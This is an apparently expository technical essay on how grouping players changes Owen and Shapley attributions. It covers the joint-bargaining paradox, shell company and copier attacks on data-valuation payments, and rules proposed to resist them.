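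The bracket is zero when the player's group has the average number of members in $T$, counting only groups that have any. If $T$ has the same number of members in every group it touches, nobody's share changes. Otherwise, grouping lowers the shares of players whose groups have more members in $T$ than average and raises the shares of players whose groups have fewer. For example, suppose $T$ has one member in one group, two in a second and three in a third. Without groups, each of the six players gets 1/6. With groups, the player in the first group gets 1/3, the two in the second still get 1/6 each, and the three in the third get 1/9 each.

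In the box game only the three-way dividend can be uneven. A player's score is the sum of its entries in the first two rows and in whichever of the last three rows applies:

| Dividend | A | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B1}: +1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| {A, B2}: +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| All three: −1, no groups | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| All three: −1, with {A}, {B1, B2} | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| All three: −1, with {A, B1}, {B2} | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |

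Under {A, B1}, {B2}, B2 receives 1/2 for opening the box with A. Because B2 is alone in its group, it also receives half of the −1 that corrects for having two keys, so its total is zero.

The same arithmetic applies to the lender's six-feature model. Suppose it contains a three-way interaction between income, the amount requested and card balances, with a dividend of −12 points. Grouping by purpose puts all three features under ability to repay, so each still gets −4. Grouping by source puts card balances under the credit bureau and the other two under the application form, so card balances get −6 and the others −3 each. An interaction between income, years in the job, card balances and missed payments would give each feature the same share under both groupings, because each grouping splits the four features into two pairs.

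### Games that grouping cannot affect

An uneven split needs at least three players, two from one group and one from another. A game whose dividends all belong to single players or pairs therefore has the same Owen value under every partition. This includes additive games and, if the analyst replaces absent features with fixed baseline values, regression models whose only terms are main effects and products of two features. The reverse doesn't quite hold, since the effects of two unevenly split dividends can cancel.

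However, the dividends come from the worth function, which can be complicated even when the model is simple. For example, suppose a logistic regression predicts default from three warning signs: low income, high card balances and missed payments. Each adds 2 to the log-odds, which start at −3. On the log-odds scale, each sign gets 2 under any grouping. On the probability scale, the prediction rises from 4.7% with no signs to 95.3% with all three, and each sign has a Shapley value of 30.2 percentage points. If the lender groups card balances with missed payments, income drops to 22.2 points and the other two rise to 34.2 each, even though the model and its predictions are unchanged.

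How the analyst removes features can also determine whether grouping matters. Suppose a model outputs its first feature, and the second and third features are exact copies of the first. If absent features are set to a fixed baseline, the first feature gets all the credit under any grouping. If they instead take values consistent with the features present, any one of the three is enough to recover the output. The Shapley value then gives each feature 1/3 of the credit, and grouping the first two changes the shares to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

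Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, measured interactions in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than people do. They chose ten stones on a board, five of each colour, and computed the interactions among them from the network's estimate of who was winning. Between 80% and 85% of the interactions were negligible, but most of the strong ones involved many stones. Interactions of that size can be uneven, so grouping can matter even when few interactions are strong. Zhou and colleagues attribute the strength of these large interactions partly to the training games, in which the two sides nearly always have similar numbers of stones, and they adjust that estimate to reduce the effect.

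### Two players against one

With three players and the groups {1, 2} and {3}, only the dividend of all three can be uneven. Without groups, players 1 and 2 together get two thirds of it. With groups they get one half. Their joint credit therefore changes by

$$-\tfrac{1}{6}\,d(\{1,2,3\})$$

and player 3's changes by the same amount in the other direction. The pair loses from grouping if the three-way dividend is positive and gains if it is negative. The two keys gained 1/6 because their dividend with A was −1. Two of the three identical features lost 1/6 because theirs was +1.

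It isn't obvious why the sign should work this way. Written out for three players, the dividend is

$$d(\{1,2,3\})=\bigl[v(\{1,2,3\})-v(\{1,3\})-v(\{2,3\})+v(\{3\})\bigr]-\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

The first bracket measures how much players 1 and 2 complement each other when player 3 is present, and the second measures this when player 3 is absent. So the pair gains if player 3 makes them less complementary. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, similarly proves that players in larger games profit from merging their resources when other players reduce the colluding players' complementarity, and lose when other players increase it.

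The exact size of the change also follows from the shares. If two players merge and everyone else stays alone, each coalition of $t$ players that contains both of them changes their joint credit by

$$-\frac{t-2}{t(t-1)}\,d(T)$$

The fraction is 0 for $t=2$, 1/6 for both $t=3$ and $t=4$, and 3/20 for $t=5$. It shrinks slowly after that, so interactions among many players still have a considerable effect.

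### The joint-bargaining paradox

Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that players can do worse by bargaining as a bloc, though one might expect them to do better. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox or the Harsanyi paradox. The clearest case is *pure bargaining*, where nobody gains anything unless everybody agrees, so the only dividend belongs to the full set of players, and it is positive. If ten people must agree on how to share a sum, each expects a tenth. If five of them form a union, there are six parties, so the union gets a sixth and each of its members gets a thirtieth.

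Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, reach the same conclusion from a different theory of bargaining, which treats a group as an institutional player with its own combined preferences. In their theory, forming a group is never advantageous in pure bargaining, but it can be when smaller sets of players can gain something without the rest.

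Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis (2003), in *Coalition structure values in differential information economies*, built an example in which the same two people gain or lose from joining forces depending on what they know. Agents 1 and 2 have uncertain incomes and want insurance. They can insure each other or turn to agent 3, who doesn't mind risk. If everyone can see what happened to everyone else, all these arrangements work. If agents 1 and 2 can't check each other's losses, each could make false claims, so they can't insure each other without agent 3, who can see everything. Only the worth of {1, 2} differs between the two cases:

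| | Everyone informed | Agents 1 and 2 can't check each other |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of {1} and of {2} | 1 | 1 |
| Worth of {3} | 43/16 | 43/16 |
| Worth of {1, 2} | 5/2 | 2 |
| Worth of {1, 3} and of {2, 3} | 31/8 | 31/8 |
| Worth of all three | 83/16 | 83/16 |
| Three-way dividend | −3/8 | +1/8 |
| Agent 1 or 2, bargaining alone | 39/32 | 109/96 |
| Agent 1 or 2, bargaining as a pair | 40/32 | 108/96 |

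The three-player rule reproduces both results. When everyone is informed, the pair gains a sixth of 3/8, or 1/32 each. When agents 1 and 2 can't check each other, the pair loses a sixth of 1/8, or 1/96 each.

Krasa and colleagues explain the loss by saying that agent 3's information becomes more valuable as more people depend on it. The intuition is right, but the inequality they offer to support it compares the worth of all three agents with the worth of {1, 3}. Neither number changes with what the agents know, so the inequality also holds when the pair gains. The dividend instead compares what agent 3 adds to agents 1 and 2 separately with what agent 3 adds to the pair, in each case beyond what agent 3 earns alone. Agent 3 adds 3/16 to each of them separately, for a total of 3/8. Agent 3 adds 1/2 to the pair, which is more than 3/8, when agents 1 and 2 can't insure each other, and nothing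 when they can.

People who lose by belonging to a group may leave it. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga let each member of one group choose between staying and acting alone, with the Owen value for the resulting partition as the payoff. They prove that if players switch one at a time, and only when they gain by it, they always reach an arrangement that no single player wants to change. They check the claim on the games $u_T$ and then add these up, weighted by their dividends. Owners of training data can make the same calculation when deciding whether to split up or merge.

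### Weighting groups by size

Chae and Heidhues explain the paradox by saying that when players form a group, they exchange several "rights to talk" for a single shared one, which helps the outsiders. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, gives the phrase an exact meaning in a model of negotiation. Each group picks a member at random to draft a proposal, which the other members must approve. One group's proposal then goes to everyone else. In an earlier version of the model, every group's proposal had the same chance of going forward, and the outcome was the Owen value. In the new version, the chance is proportional to the group's size, so every player is equally likely to have their proposal go forward.

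The resulting value divides credit between groups by a *weighted Shapley value* of the quotient game, with each group's size as its weight (Vidal-Puga 2012, the published version of the paper). It splits each dividend between groups in proportion to their sizes, whereas the Owen value would split it equally. In pure bargaining, the union of five out of ten now gets half the total, so its members lose nothing by joining. In the insurance example where agents 1 and 2 can't check each other, each gets 112/96 as part of the pair, compared with 109/96 alone.

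The size-weighted rule has its own sensitivity to interactions, though, and for feature attribution it may be a worse one. With three players, the pair {1, 2} gets two thirds of the three-way dividend whether it forms a group or not. What changes is the pair's share of the dividends of {1, 3} and {2, 3}, which rises from one half to two thirds. Grouping therefore changes the pair's credit by

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\bigl(d(\{1,3\})+d(\{2,3\})\bigr)$$

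In the insurance example, both of these dividends are 3/16 whatever the agents know, so Vidal-Puga finds the same gain of 1/32 per person in both cases. But pairwise interactions, which didn't matter under the Owen value, now do, and they can be negative. For the three identical features, grouping two of them cuts their joint credit from 2/3 to 1/3 and leaves 2/3 for the third, a larger loss than under the Owen value. Vidal-Puga's published result is that the paradox disappears for *convex* games, in which a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows, but models with redundant features don't give convex games.

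A second drawback is that a null player can receive credit and change the other players' shares. Suppose players 1 and 2 can produce 1 together and nothing separately, and player 3 adds nothing to any coalition. Without player 3, players 1 and 2 would each get 1/2. If player 3 joins player 2's group, that group has two of the three players and gets 2/3 of the total. Players 2 and 3 split the extra 1/6 equally, so player 2 gets 7/12 and player 3 gets 1/12, while player 1's share falls to 1/3.

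Vidal-Puga defends letting a group gain from members who produce nothing. He argues that a game describes what players can produce, and that such a member may still have bargaining power. Hart and Kurz had earlier given the example of a negotiator who must check with a spouse before agreeing, so the other side has to convince two people. The argument is reasonable for people, but a column that a model ignores has no bargaining power. Under such a rule, an analyst could still raise the score of any group of features by adding ignored columns to it.

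Weighting each group by the number of its members in $T$ would prevent this, but it would also undo the grouping, because every member of $T$ would again get $1/|T|$ of the dividend, as under the Shapley value. Other weights lie between the two rules. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives from a set of axioms a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a power $\alpha\geq 0$, which still has to be chosen. With $\alpha=0$ size has no effect, and with $\alpha=1$ bargaining power is proportional to size.

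### Attribution conflicts in neural networks

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, call this same mismatch between a group's score and the sum of its members' scores an attribution conflict. ("Coalition" in their title means a group.) In their example, one analyst divides a sentence into words and another divides it into smaller tokens, so "raining" is one player for the first analyst and two for the second.

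They work with two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction takes effect only if all of its members are present, as when "raining cats and dogs" means heavy rain. An OR interaction takes effect if any member is present, as with the negative words in "boring and disappointing". They split the model's output into a part for each kind and choose the split that makes the total strength of all the interactions as small as possible. Writing $I(T)$ for the combined AND and OR effect of $T$, they prove that the Shapley value gives each member $I(T)/|T|$. They then define the attribution of a group $S$ as

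$$a(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{|S|}{|T|}\,I(T)$$

so that only interactions containing the whole group count towards it. Their main theorem says what is left over:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i=a(S)+\sum_{\substack{T\cap S\neq\emptyset\\ T\not\supseteq S}}\frac{|T\cap S|}{|T|}\,I(T)$$

On this account, conflicts come from interactions that cover part of the group but not all of it.

The theorem is correct for $a(S)$, but $a(S)$ isn't the *group Shapley value*, the score that the group gets as a single player in the quotient game. Zheng and colleagues introduce the problem as a clash between attributions under two partitions, and for Shapley values that means comparing the group Shapley value with the *summed Shapley value*, the total of the members' individual scores. The shares derived above show when those two differ. They also hold for OR interactions, where the first member to arrive takes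 the credit instead of the last. For a group $S$ of at least two players, with everyone else alone, the two accounts disagree in most cases:

| Members of the interaction | Conflict with $a(S)$ | Group and summed Shapley values differ |
|---|---|---|
| One member of $S$, with or without outsiders | yes | no |
| Several members of $S$ but not all, no outsiders | yes | no |
| Several members of $S$ but not all, and outsiders | yes | yes |
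| All of $S$, no outsiders | no | no |
| All of $S$, and outsiders | no | yes |

An example in the paper has four variables, the group {1, 2}, and three interactions, {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4}. Grouping changes how the Shapley value divides only {1, 2, 3, 4}, of which variables 1 and 2 together get half as individuals and a third as a group. Zheng and colleagues' theorem instead attributes the conflict to {2, 3, 4}, which contains only one member of the group. Grouping doesn't change how that interaction is divided, because variable 2 gets a third of it alone and the group gets a third of it as a unit.

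In a purely additive model, no interaction contains two features, so $a(S)$ is 0 for every group of two or more, however important its members are. The group Shapley value, by contrast, equals the sum of the members' scores. Zheng and colleagues also prove that, in any model, $a(S)$ is 0 for a group with a null member, meaning a feature the model ignores. Under the size-weighted rule, null members could instead raise a group's credit.

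In the box-and-keys game, $a(S)$ also depends on whether the game is described with AND or OR interactions. The dividends found earlier use only AND interactions, with a total strength of 3. The same game can be described using only OR interactions: +1 for A, +1 for "B1 or B2", and −1 for "any of the three". The total strength is again 3, and no mixture of the two kinds has a smaller total. Both descriptions give the same Shapley values, but for the two keys as a group, $a(S)$ is −2/3 under the first and +1/3 under the second. Since their total strengths are equal, preferring the smallest total doesn't settle which description to use. The group Shapley value is 1/2 under both because it depends only on the worths.

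$a(S)$ may be useful for finding sets of inputs that a network handles as one unit. Zheng and colleagues score this with a ratio $Q(S)$ between 0 and 1. It divides the strength of the interactions that contain the whole group by the strength of all interactions that include any of its members, with each interaction weighted by the fraction of its inputs that belong to the group. To test the score, they trained networks on 20 artificial functions with interactions they had chosen. The average score was 0.948 for groups that always appeared whole in the interactions, 0.590 for groups that appeared sometimes whole and sometimes in part, and 0.013 for groups that appeared only in part. The networks had therefore learned the intended interactions, and the score recovered them. This test checks the measurement but doesn't establish whether groups with high scores are the right ones to report.

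The tests on language are closer to an analyst's problem. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT-large and LLaMA, to judge whether film reviews were positive, and picked ten words from each sentence as players. In one review, "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743 with BERT and 0.746 with LLaMA. In another, they chose "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half, and it scored 0.425 with BERT. A reader would expect the first phrase to score higher, and it is encouraging that two quite different models agree so closely on it. But 0.425 is still far above the 0.013 of the artificial functions, and an analyst can't tell from two hand-picked phrases where to draw the line between a phrase that counts as one player and a pair of words that doesn't.

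## Training data, and whether regrouping others may change an owner's share

People who sell training data can choose how they are grouped, unlike words in a sentence. A company can register one account or ten, and if its payment depends on how many it registers, it has a reason to pick the most profitable number. Its choice can also change what other sellers receive, even though nobody's data have changed. Some researchers think a valuation rule should prevent this, but such a rule has drawbacks.

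### From examples to owners

Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, can score every training example, but payments usually go to whoever supplied the examples. An owner's payment can be the sum of its examples' Shapley values, or it can be the group Shapley value, which treats the owner's whole dataset as one player. Ghorbani and Zou used the group value for 22 health centres. It takes much less computation than the sum, and *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most work on valuing groups of data has used it.

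An owner's group value can differ from the summed value of the owner's records. If box A and keys B1 and B2 represent three training records and one owner holds both keys, that owner gets 1/2 under the group value but 1/3 under the summed value.

### The shell company attack

Lee and colleagues noticed that an owner can often raise its group Shapley value by splitting its data among subsidiaries. They call this a *shell company attack*.

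For example, suppose a model's error starts at 1 and halves with every batch of records, so that $s$ batches are worth $1-1/2^s$. Companies X and Y own four batches each:

| Accounts | X's total | Y's total |
|---|---|---|
| X has one, Y has one | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| X has one, Y has four | 0.363 | 0.633 |
| X has four, Y has four | 0.498 | 0.498 |

When Y splits, X loses more than a quarter of its payment. X can respond by splitting too. Both companies then receive their original payments, but there are four times as many accounts. The summed Shapley value gives each company 0.498 in all three cases.

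Lee and colleagues give a condition under which splitting pays. Let $\bar U(s)$ be the expected worth of $s$ examples drawn at random from one population, and let $g(s)=\bar U(s+1)-\bar U(s)$ be the expected gain from one more example. If

$$g(s)-2g(s+1)+g(s+2)>0$$

for every $s$, then splitting any group in two raises its expected total. The left side is the third difference of expected utility. At $s=0$ it equals the dividend of three interchangeable players, which determined whether a pair gained or lost by merging. Economists call the condition *prudence*, and it usually comes up in the study of behaviour under risk. For a model that keeps improving at a falling rate, it means that the fall itself slows down, as it does on many learning curves that level off.

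The proof compares how much the two pieces overlap early and late in the arrival order. If the pieces have $a$ and $b$ examples and $x$ other examples are already present, their overlap is

$$\Delta(x)=\bar U(x+a)+\bar U(x+b)-\bar U(x)-\bar U(x+a+b)$$

With $K$ other groups, splitting changes the owner's expected total by

$$\frac{1}{(K+1)(K+2)}\sum_{m=0}^{K}(K-2m)\,\bar\Delta_m$$

where $\bar\Delta_m$ is the average overlap when $m$ of the other groups are present. The weights are positive when fewer than half of the other groups are present and negative when more than half are. A positive third difference makes the overlap shrink as data accumulate, so the positive terms outweigh the negative ones. With one other group and single examples throughout, the sum reduces to one sixth of the third difference, which matches the rule for three players.

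If the third difference is negative for every $s$, the same proof with the inequalities reversed shows that owners profit from merging, as the keys' owner does in the box game. Learning curves can also be S-shaped, where performance improves little until there are enough data and then improves rapidly. The third difference then changes sign along the curve, and the condition gives no general answer. The condition also does not cover owners with different kinds of data, because it assumes that all examples come from the same population.

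### Five axioms and the rule they determine

To rule out gains of this kind, Lee and colleagues propose five axioms for a rule that gives each group in a partition a score:

- Null player: a group gets nothing if no subset of its members ever changes the worth of a coalition.
- Symmetry: two groups of the same size get equal scores if their members can be paired so that replacing any of them with their partners never changes the worth.
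- Linearity: Shapley's additivity, extended to weighted sums of worth functions.
- Efficiency: as for the Shapley value, with groups in place of players.
- Faithfulness: a group that appears in two partitions gets the same score in both.

A more descriptive name for the last axiom is *partition invariance*. The null player axiom is weaker than the usual version for groups. Suppose a group contains a useful example and a mislabelled one that exactly cancels it. The group adds nothing as a unit, but its members change the worth separately, so the axiom allows the group a nonzero score.

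Lee and colleagues prove that the summed Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all five axioms. When every example is its own group, the first four axioms are Shapley's, so each example must get its Shapley value. If we then combine some examples into a group $S$ and leave the rest alone, the examples outside $S$ keep their scores by partition invariance. By efficiency, $S$ gets what is left, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values. Regrouping the examples outside $S$ in any way doesn't change the score of $S$, again by partition invariance.

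The argument starts from single examples, so it depends on what counts as an example. A publisher can submit a book as one document or as 300 pages, and a hospital can list patients or visits. Partition invariance applies only to regroupings of a fixed list of examples, so it does not rule out an owner changing their share by changing the list.

### Why no rule can also have the quotient property

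The Owen value has the quotient property, meaning that each group's total equals its Shapley value in the quotient game. No rule that reduces to the Shapley value when every player is its own group can have both this property and partition invariance. The box game proves this. In the partition {A}, {B1}, {B2}, A must receive its Shapley value, 2/3. In the partition {A}, {B1, B2}, the quotient game has two players, neither of which produces value alone, so the quotient property requires A to receive 1/2. But {A} is a group in both partitions, so partition invariance requires A's two scores to be equal.

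The Owen value satisfies the quotient property but not partition invariance, while the summed Shapley value satisfies partition invariance but not the quotient property. When grouping does not change a game's Shapley values, both values satisfy both properties.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, prove that if a platform pays every reported account its exact Shapley value, it can't guarantee that no owner gains by opening more accounts. Their counterexample is equivalent to the box that opens only with A, B1 and B2 together, where the owner of B1 and B2 gets 1/2 with one account and 2/3 with two. They consider such complementary data natural in machine learning, since one provider may own both halves of a translation pair.

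More generally, if $n$ owners are all indispensable and one of them splits into $k$ accounts, that owner's share rises from $1/n$ to $k/(n+k-1)$. Each additional account adds less than the last, so a fixed fee per account would eventually make further splitting unprofitable.

### Royalties and patient groups

Lee and colleagues tested the shell company attack on the *Shapley royalty share*, a scheme for paying copyright holders that Wang, Deng and colleagues proposed in *An economic solution to copyright challenges of generative AI* (2024). Each holder's share is their group Shapley value divided by the total for all holders. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator, on the logos of four brands, with 30 images per brand. A coalition's worth was the average log-likelihood of 20 images of one brand's logo under the resulting model.

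They then split Google's images into groups of 20 and 10, and did the same with Sprite's, without altering any image. The group-based royalty shares of these two brands rose substantially, and the others' fell. Google and Sprite received more than Vodafone for images generated from the prompt "A logo by Vodafone". Shares based on summed Shapley values stayed stable, but only estimation error could have changed them, because their formula doesn't use the grouping. Their stability is therefore less informative than how much one split per brand distorted the group-based shares.

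In a second test, which involved no attack, Lee and colleagues used the records of 442 people with diabetes to predict how the disease would progress over a year. They grouped the people by sex, age, body mass index, or any combination of these, which gave seven partitions of between 2 and 18 groups. For each partition, they added up the group Shapley values of all the groups that shared a trait, such as being young. Only four of the partitions separate people by age, yet the young, the middle-aged and the old each came first in at least one. When individual Shapley values were summed instead, the young always came first. An analyst who reported only one grouping could therefore have named any age group as the most valuable for prediction without intending to mislead.

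Summed values take more computation because the underlying game has one player per example. Lee and colleagues reduce this computation by estimating the group's sum directly. A large random coalition usually contains members of the group in roughly the same proportion as the full dataset, so they only need to measure how the coalition's worth changes when one example from the group replaces one from outside it. For a group that makes up a fixed fraction of $n$ examples, the number of coalitions to evaluate grows only slightly faster than $n$, whereas summing separate estimates to the same accuracy requires roughly $n^2$ growth.

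### When owners act as units

A hospital usually joins a data pool with all its records or not at all. A coalition with only half of a hospital's records may never form in practice, and the group Shapley value excludes such coalitions. There is good reason to exclude them if the pool's managers want to know what each hospital's participation is worth.

In *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model*, Kwon, Lee and Pouliot (2024) similarly treat groups of parameters in economic models as the players. One such group might be the parameters that differ between China and the United States in a model of misallocated capital. Once the groups are given, the group Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies Shapley's four axioms at the group level. Kwon, Lee and Pouliot consider it reasonable to assume that the groups are known in many economic applications. The main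 objection doesn't apply here, because parameters can't change the grouping as a data owner could by opening shell companies.

Data owners can also cheat by manipulating their own data. In federated learning, each participant, or client, keeps its data on its own machines, and a server requests training runs on different subsets. A client's summed Shapley value rises with the scores of some runs and falls with the scores of others. The client can therefore secretly use all its data in runs where a high score helps it, and corrupt its data in runs where a high score hurts it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, simulated this with three clients who held 11 or 12 blocks of data between them. In three kinds of federated learning, the attack raised the cheating client's total by 106%, 139% and 210%.

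Zheng, Cai and colleagues prove that a linear and efficient rule makes honesty the best strategy only if clients' totals depend solely on the worth of combinations of *complete* datasets. The proof assumes that each client believes its real, complete dataset produces the best model. The summed Shapley value does not meet this condition. They propose replacing it with Truth-Shapley, which uses the Owen value's formula with clients as groups and blocks as players. The attack produced no gain under Truth-Shapley.

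This result conflicts with partition invariance. Only the summed Shapley value satisfies Lee and colleagues' five axioms, but it rewards clients who misreport partial datasets. Truth-Shapley removes that incentive, but a client's total is its group Shapley value, so the shell company attack still works. The better choice depends on who holds the data and how well the platform knows the owners. Misreporting is of little concern to a marketplace that stores everyone's data, because it can run every coalition itself, while a federation of well-known hospitals has little reason to worry about shell companies.

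For platforms that don't know who their sellers are, Burnat and Davidson propose grouping submissions by evidence of common origin and then calculating values in the quotient game. They tested this in a simulated market with eight providers and 60 examples each. When one provider split its data into three accounts, its Shapley payment rose by a factor of 1.60. Grouping the accounts by their true owner removed the gain. The factor was still 1.61 when examples were grouped by similarity, because the parts of a dataset needn't resemble each other. A looser similarity threshold merged the data of independent providers and raised the factor to 1.84.

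Mistakes about ownership can therefore change the group Shapley value. If an owner only splits its data across accounts, the summed value doesn't change, because it is still a sum over the same examples. This seems to be the best practical reason to prefer the summed value in an anonymous market.

How records are divided among owners matters even when all participants are honest. Si and Pei (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions*, look for the smallest set of records that would reverse two owners' ranking if moved from one to the other. Such a set always exists if extra data never hurt. A small set suggests that a few powerful records explain the higher-ranked owner's lead. Moving records between two owners can change a third owner's payment if the platform pays group values, but not if it pays summed values.

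### Merging under the Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition equal weight. In the box game, A adds 1 to three of the four possible coalitions of keys, so its score is 3/4. Each key adds 1 only when it joins A alone, so its score is 1/4. If the keys merge into one player, that player and A each score 1/2. This equals the keys' combined score before the merge, but A's score has fallen from 3/4.

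*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) states the merging property as an axiom called *2-efficiency*, under which two players who merge receive the sum of their previous scores. The Banzhaf value is the only one that satisfies this axiom together with symmetry, linearity and the null player condition.

Dividends explain both the property and A's loss. The Banzhaf value gives each member of a coalition $T$ the fraction $1/2^{|T|-1}$ of $T$'s dividend. When two members merge, $T$ has one player fewer, so the fraction doubles. The merged player gets what its two parts used to get together, but every other member of $T$ gets twice its previous share. A's share of the three-way dividend goes from −1/4 to −1/2, which is its entire loss. So two players gain nothing by merging under the Banzhaf value, but their merger can still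 reduce a third player's share, and the value isn't partition invariant.

The Banzhaf scores also needn't sum to the output. In the box game, they add up to 5/4 with separate keys and to 1 with merged keys, while the output is 1 in both cases. A platform with a fixed budget would have to rescale them, which destroys the neutrality. With separate keys, the rescaled scores are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so the keys' owner gets 2/5 instead of 1/2 and would prefer to merge them. In the box that needs all three players, the rescaled scores are 1/3 each, and an owner of two players would prefer to keep them separate.

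Even without rescaling, the property covers only pairs. Burnat and Davidson show that if two owners are both indispensable and one of them splits into $k$ accounts, the accounts' Banzhaf values add up to $k/2^k$. The total is 1/2 for either one or two accounts, but 3/8 for three. In their simulated market, splitting into three accounts reduced a provider's Banzhaf total to 93% of its original level. An owner with three legitimate subsidiaries would therefore receive a lower total by listing them separately.

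### Copied data

Copying data, unlike splitting them, adds examples. In a *copier attack*, an owner duplicates valuable data, either its own or someone else's, to collect more credit. Han and colleagues assume that a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already contains the original. They call a rule *replication robust* if copying never increases an owner's total credit. They prove that the Shapley value isn't replication robust in submodular games, where a player's marginal contribution never grows as the coalition gets larger.

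A small example illustrates the differences between rules. Suppose owners X and Y hold the same record, either copy is enough to produce a worth of 1, and X then makes another copy:

| Rule | X's total before copying | X keeps the copy in the same account | X puts the copy in a second account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Summed Shapley value | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Banzhaf value of each account | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
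| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If X copies an example and keeps the copy in its own account, its group Shapley value doesn't change, because the quotient game is the same as before. Its summed Shapley value rises, because the game now has three identical examples and X owns two of them. So the summing rule, which stops owners from gaining by splitting their data among shell companies, makes copying profitable even for an owner with a single account.

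Under the Banzhaf value, X's total stays at 1/2 when X opens a second account. This follows from the merging property, because merging the copy with the original restores the first game. A third account would reduce X's total to 3/8. But the second account lowers Y's score from 1/2 to 1/4, so if the platform divides a fixed sum in proportion to the scores, X still receives two thirds of it. Leave-one-out gives X no reason to copy the record, but it pays neither owner anything, even though the model needs the record.

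Copying doesn't always increase an owner's share under the Shapley value. If there is one box and one key, each gets 1/2. If the key's owner copies it and enters both keys as players, the owner's total share falls to 1/3. The box game isn't submodular, because a key adds nothing by itself but adds 1 when the box is present.

Lee and colleagues point out that rules which stop owners from duplicating their own data can still reward people who only copy from others. Suppose X alone holds a record worth 1, and Z, who has nothing, submits a copy of it. The Shapley and Banzhaf values then both assign 1/2 to X and 1/2 to Z. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before calculating summed values. They consider it an open problem to protect against both copying and shell companies for general worth functions.

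Burnat and Davidson's method addresses copying more directly by grouping nearly identical examples and replacing each group with a standard representative, so that extra copies don't affect the training runs used for valuation. In their simulated market, copying combined with splitting multiplied a provider's Shapley payment by 1.74. With the method, the factor was 0.96 for both exact copies and near-copies.

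The method still needs a similarity threshold suited to the data. For photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain from near-copies. For news articles from AG News, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but at 0.95 the method missed the near-copies and the gain returned. Choosing the threshold amounts to choosing the coalition structure, so the platform has to justify a partition for every kind of data it trades.

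### The choice of utility

An analyst can also change the scores by changing the worth function, or utility. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, kept single examples as the players and varied the utility in ways an honest analyst could defend. They changed the minimum coalition size for training a model. For regression, they switched between the mean squared error and its square root. For classification, they varied the penalty for a false positive relative to the reward for a true positive.

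In a credit dataset, changing only the treatment of coalitions smaller than a tenth of the data could move the median example's payment by about five times the average payment, and some payments by 15 times the average. Across all the datasets and choices, for between 2% and 5% of examples, the utility would determine whether they passed a filter that drops the lowest-scoring tenth.

These shifts look larger than those from regrouping, where Y's payment rose by about a quarter and a provider's by a factor of 1.6, but they are for single examples, and some would cancel out for an owner with many. Diehl and Wilson found that an analyst could still favour randomly chosen groups of examples as a whole, so the shifts don't cancel completely. Owners decide how many accounts to open, while the platform chooses the utility and can often search, with little computation, for one that favours a particular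 owner.

Partition invariance takes away the owners' choice but can make the platform's choice harder. In the game with 22 health centres, the smallest non-empty coalition is one whole centre, with about 145 people on average. Summed values also require the worth of one person's record, or of five people's, and training on so few records may give a meaningless result. Lee and colleagues add uninformative examples with shuffled labels until the coalition reaches a minimum size. That is reasonable, but Diehl and Wilson's results show that much can depend on such decisions. The Banzhaf value gives small coalitions less weight, and its rankings were much more stable than the Shapley value's under this choice, but about as unstable under the other two.

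The utility can even determine whether grouping matters. The platform paid companies X and Y for the amount of error their data removed, and Y raised its total from 0.498 to 0.633 by splitting. Suppose the platform instead counts how many times the error has halved. Models rank exactly as before, but $s$ batches are now worth $s$, so the game is additive and each company gets 4 however many accounts it opens. The platform could therefore make shell companies pointless by changing the scale, without changing the players or the valuation rule. This works only because each batch halves the error in this example.

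### Markets with many owners

In a large market, one owner's decision to split its data matters less. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* gives an approximation for the group Shapley value of an owner $i$ among $I$ owners:

$$\phi_i\approx\frac{n_i\,c_i}{\bar n}\cdot\frac{H_{I-1}}{I},\qquad H_{I-1}=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{I-1}$$

Here $n_i$ is the owner's number of examples and $\bar n$ is the average number per owner. The factor $c_i$ measures how the owner's data differ from everyone else's in ways that affect the model's score. Since $H_{I-1}$ grows like $\log I$, the owner's value shrinks like $\log I/I$, with an error of order $1/I$. The proof assumes that the other owners are independent draws from one population and that the utility depends smoothly on the average features of the pooled data. Many real training procedures may not meet the second assumption.

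The product $n_i c_i$ is a sum over the owner's examples. If the owner splits its dataset, the products for the parts add up to the original product, and having one more owner barely changes the other factors. Any gain from splitting must therefore come almost entirely from the error term. Relative to the owner's payment, that term shrinks slowly, like $1/\log I$. Even with 3,500 owners, the most in the paper's simulation, the natural logarithm is only about 8. The result also concerns one owner at a time, so it doesn't rule out larger effects when many owners reorganise together.

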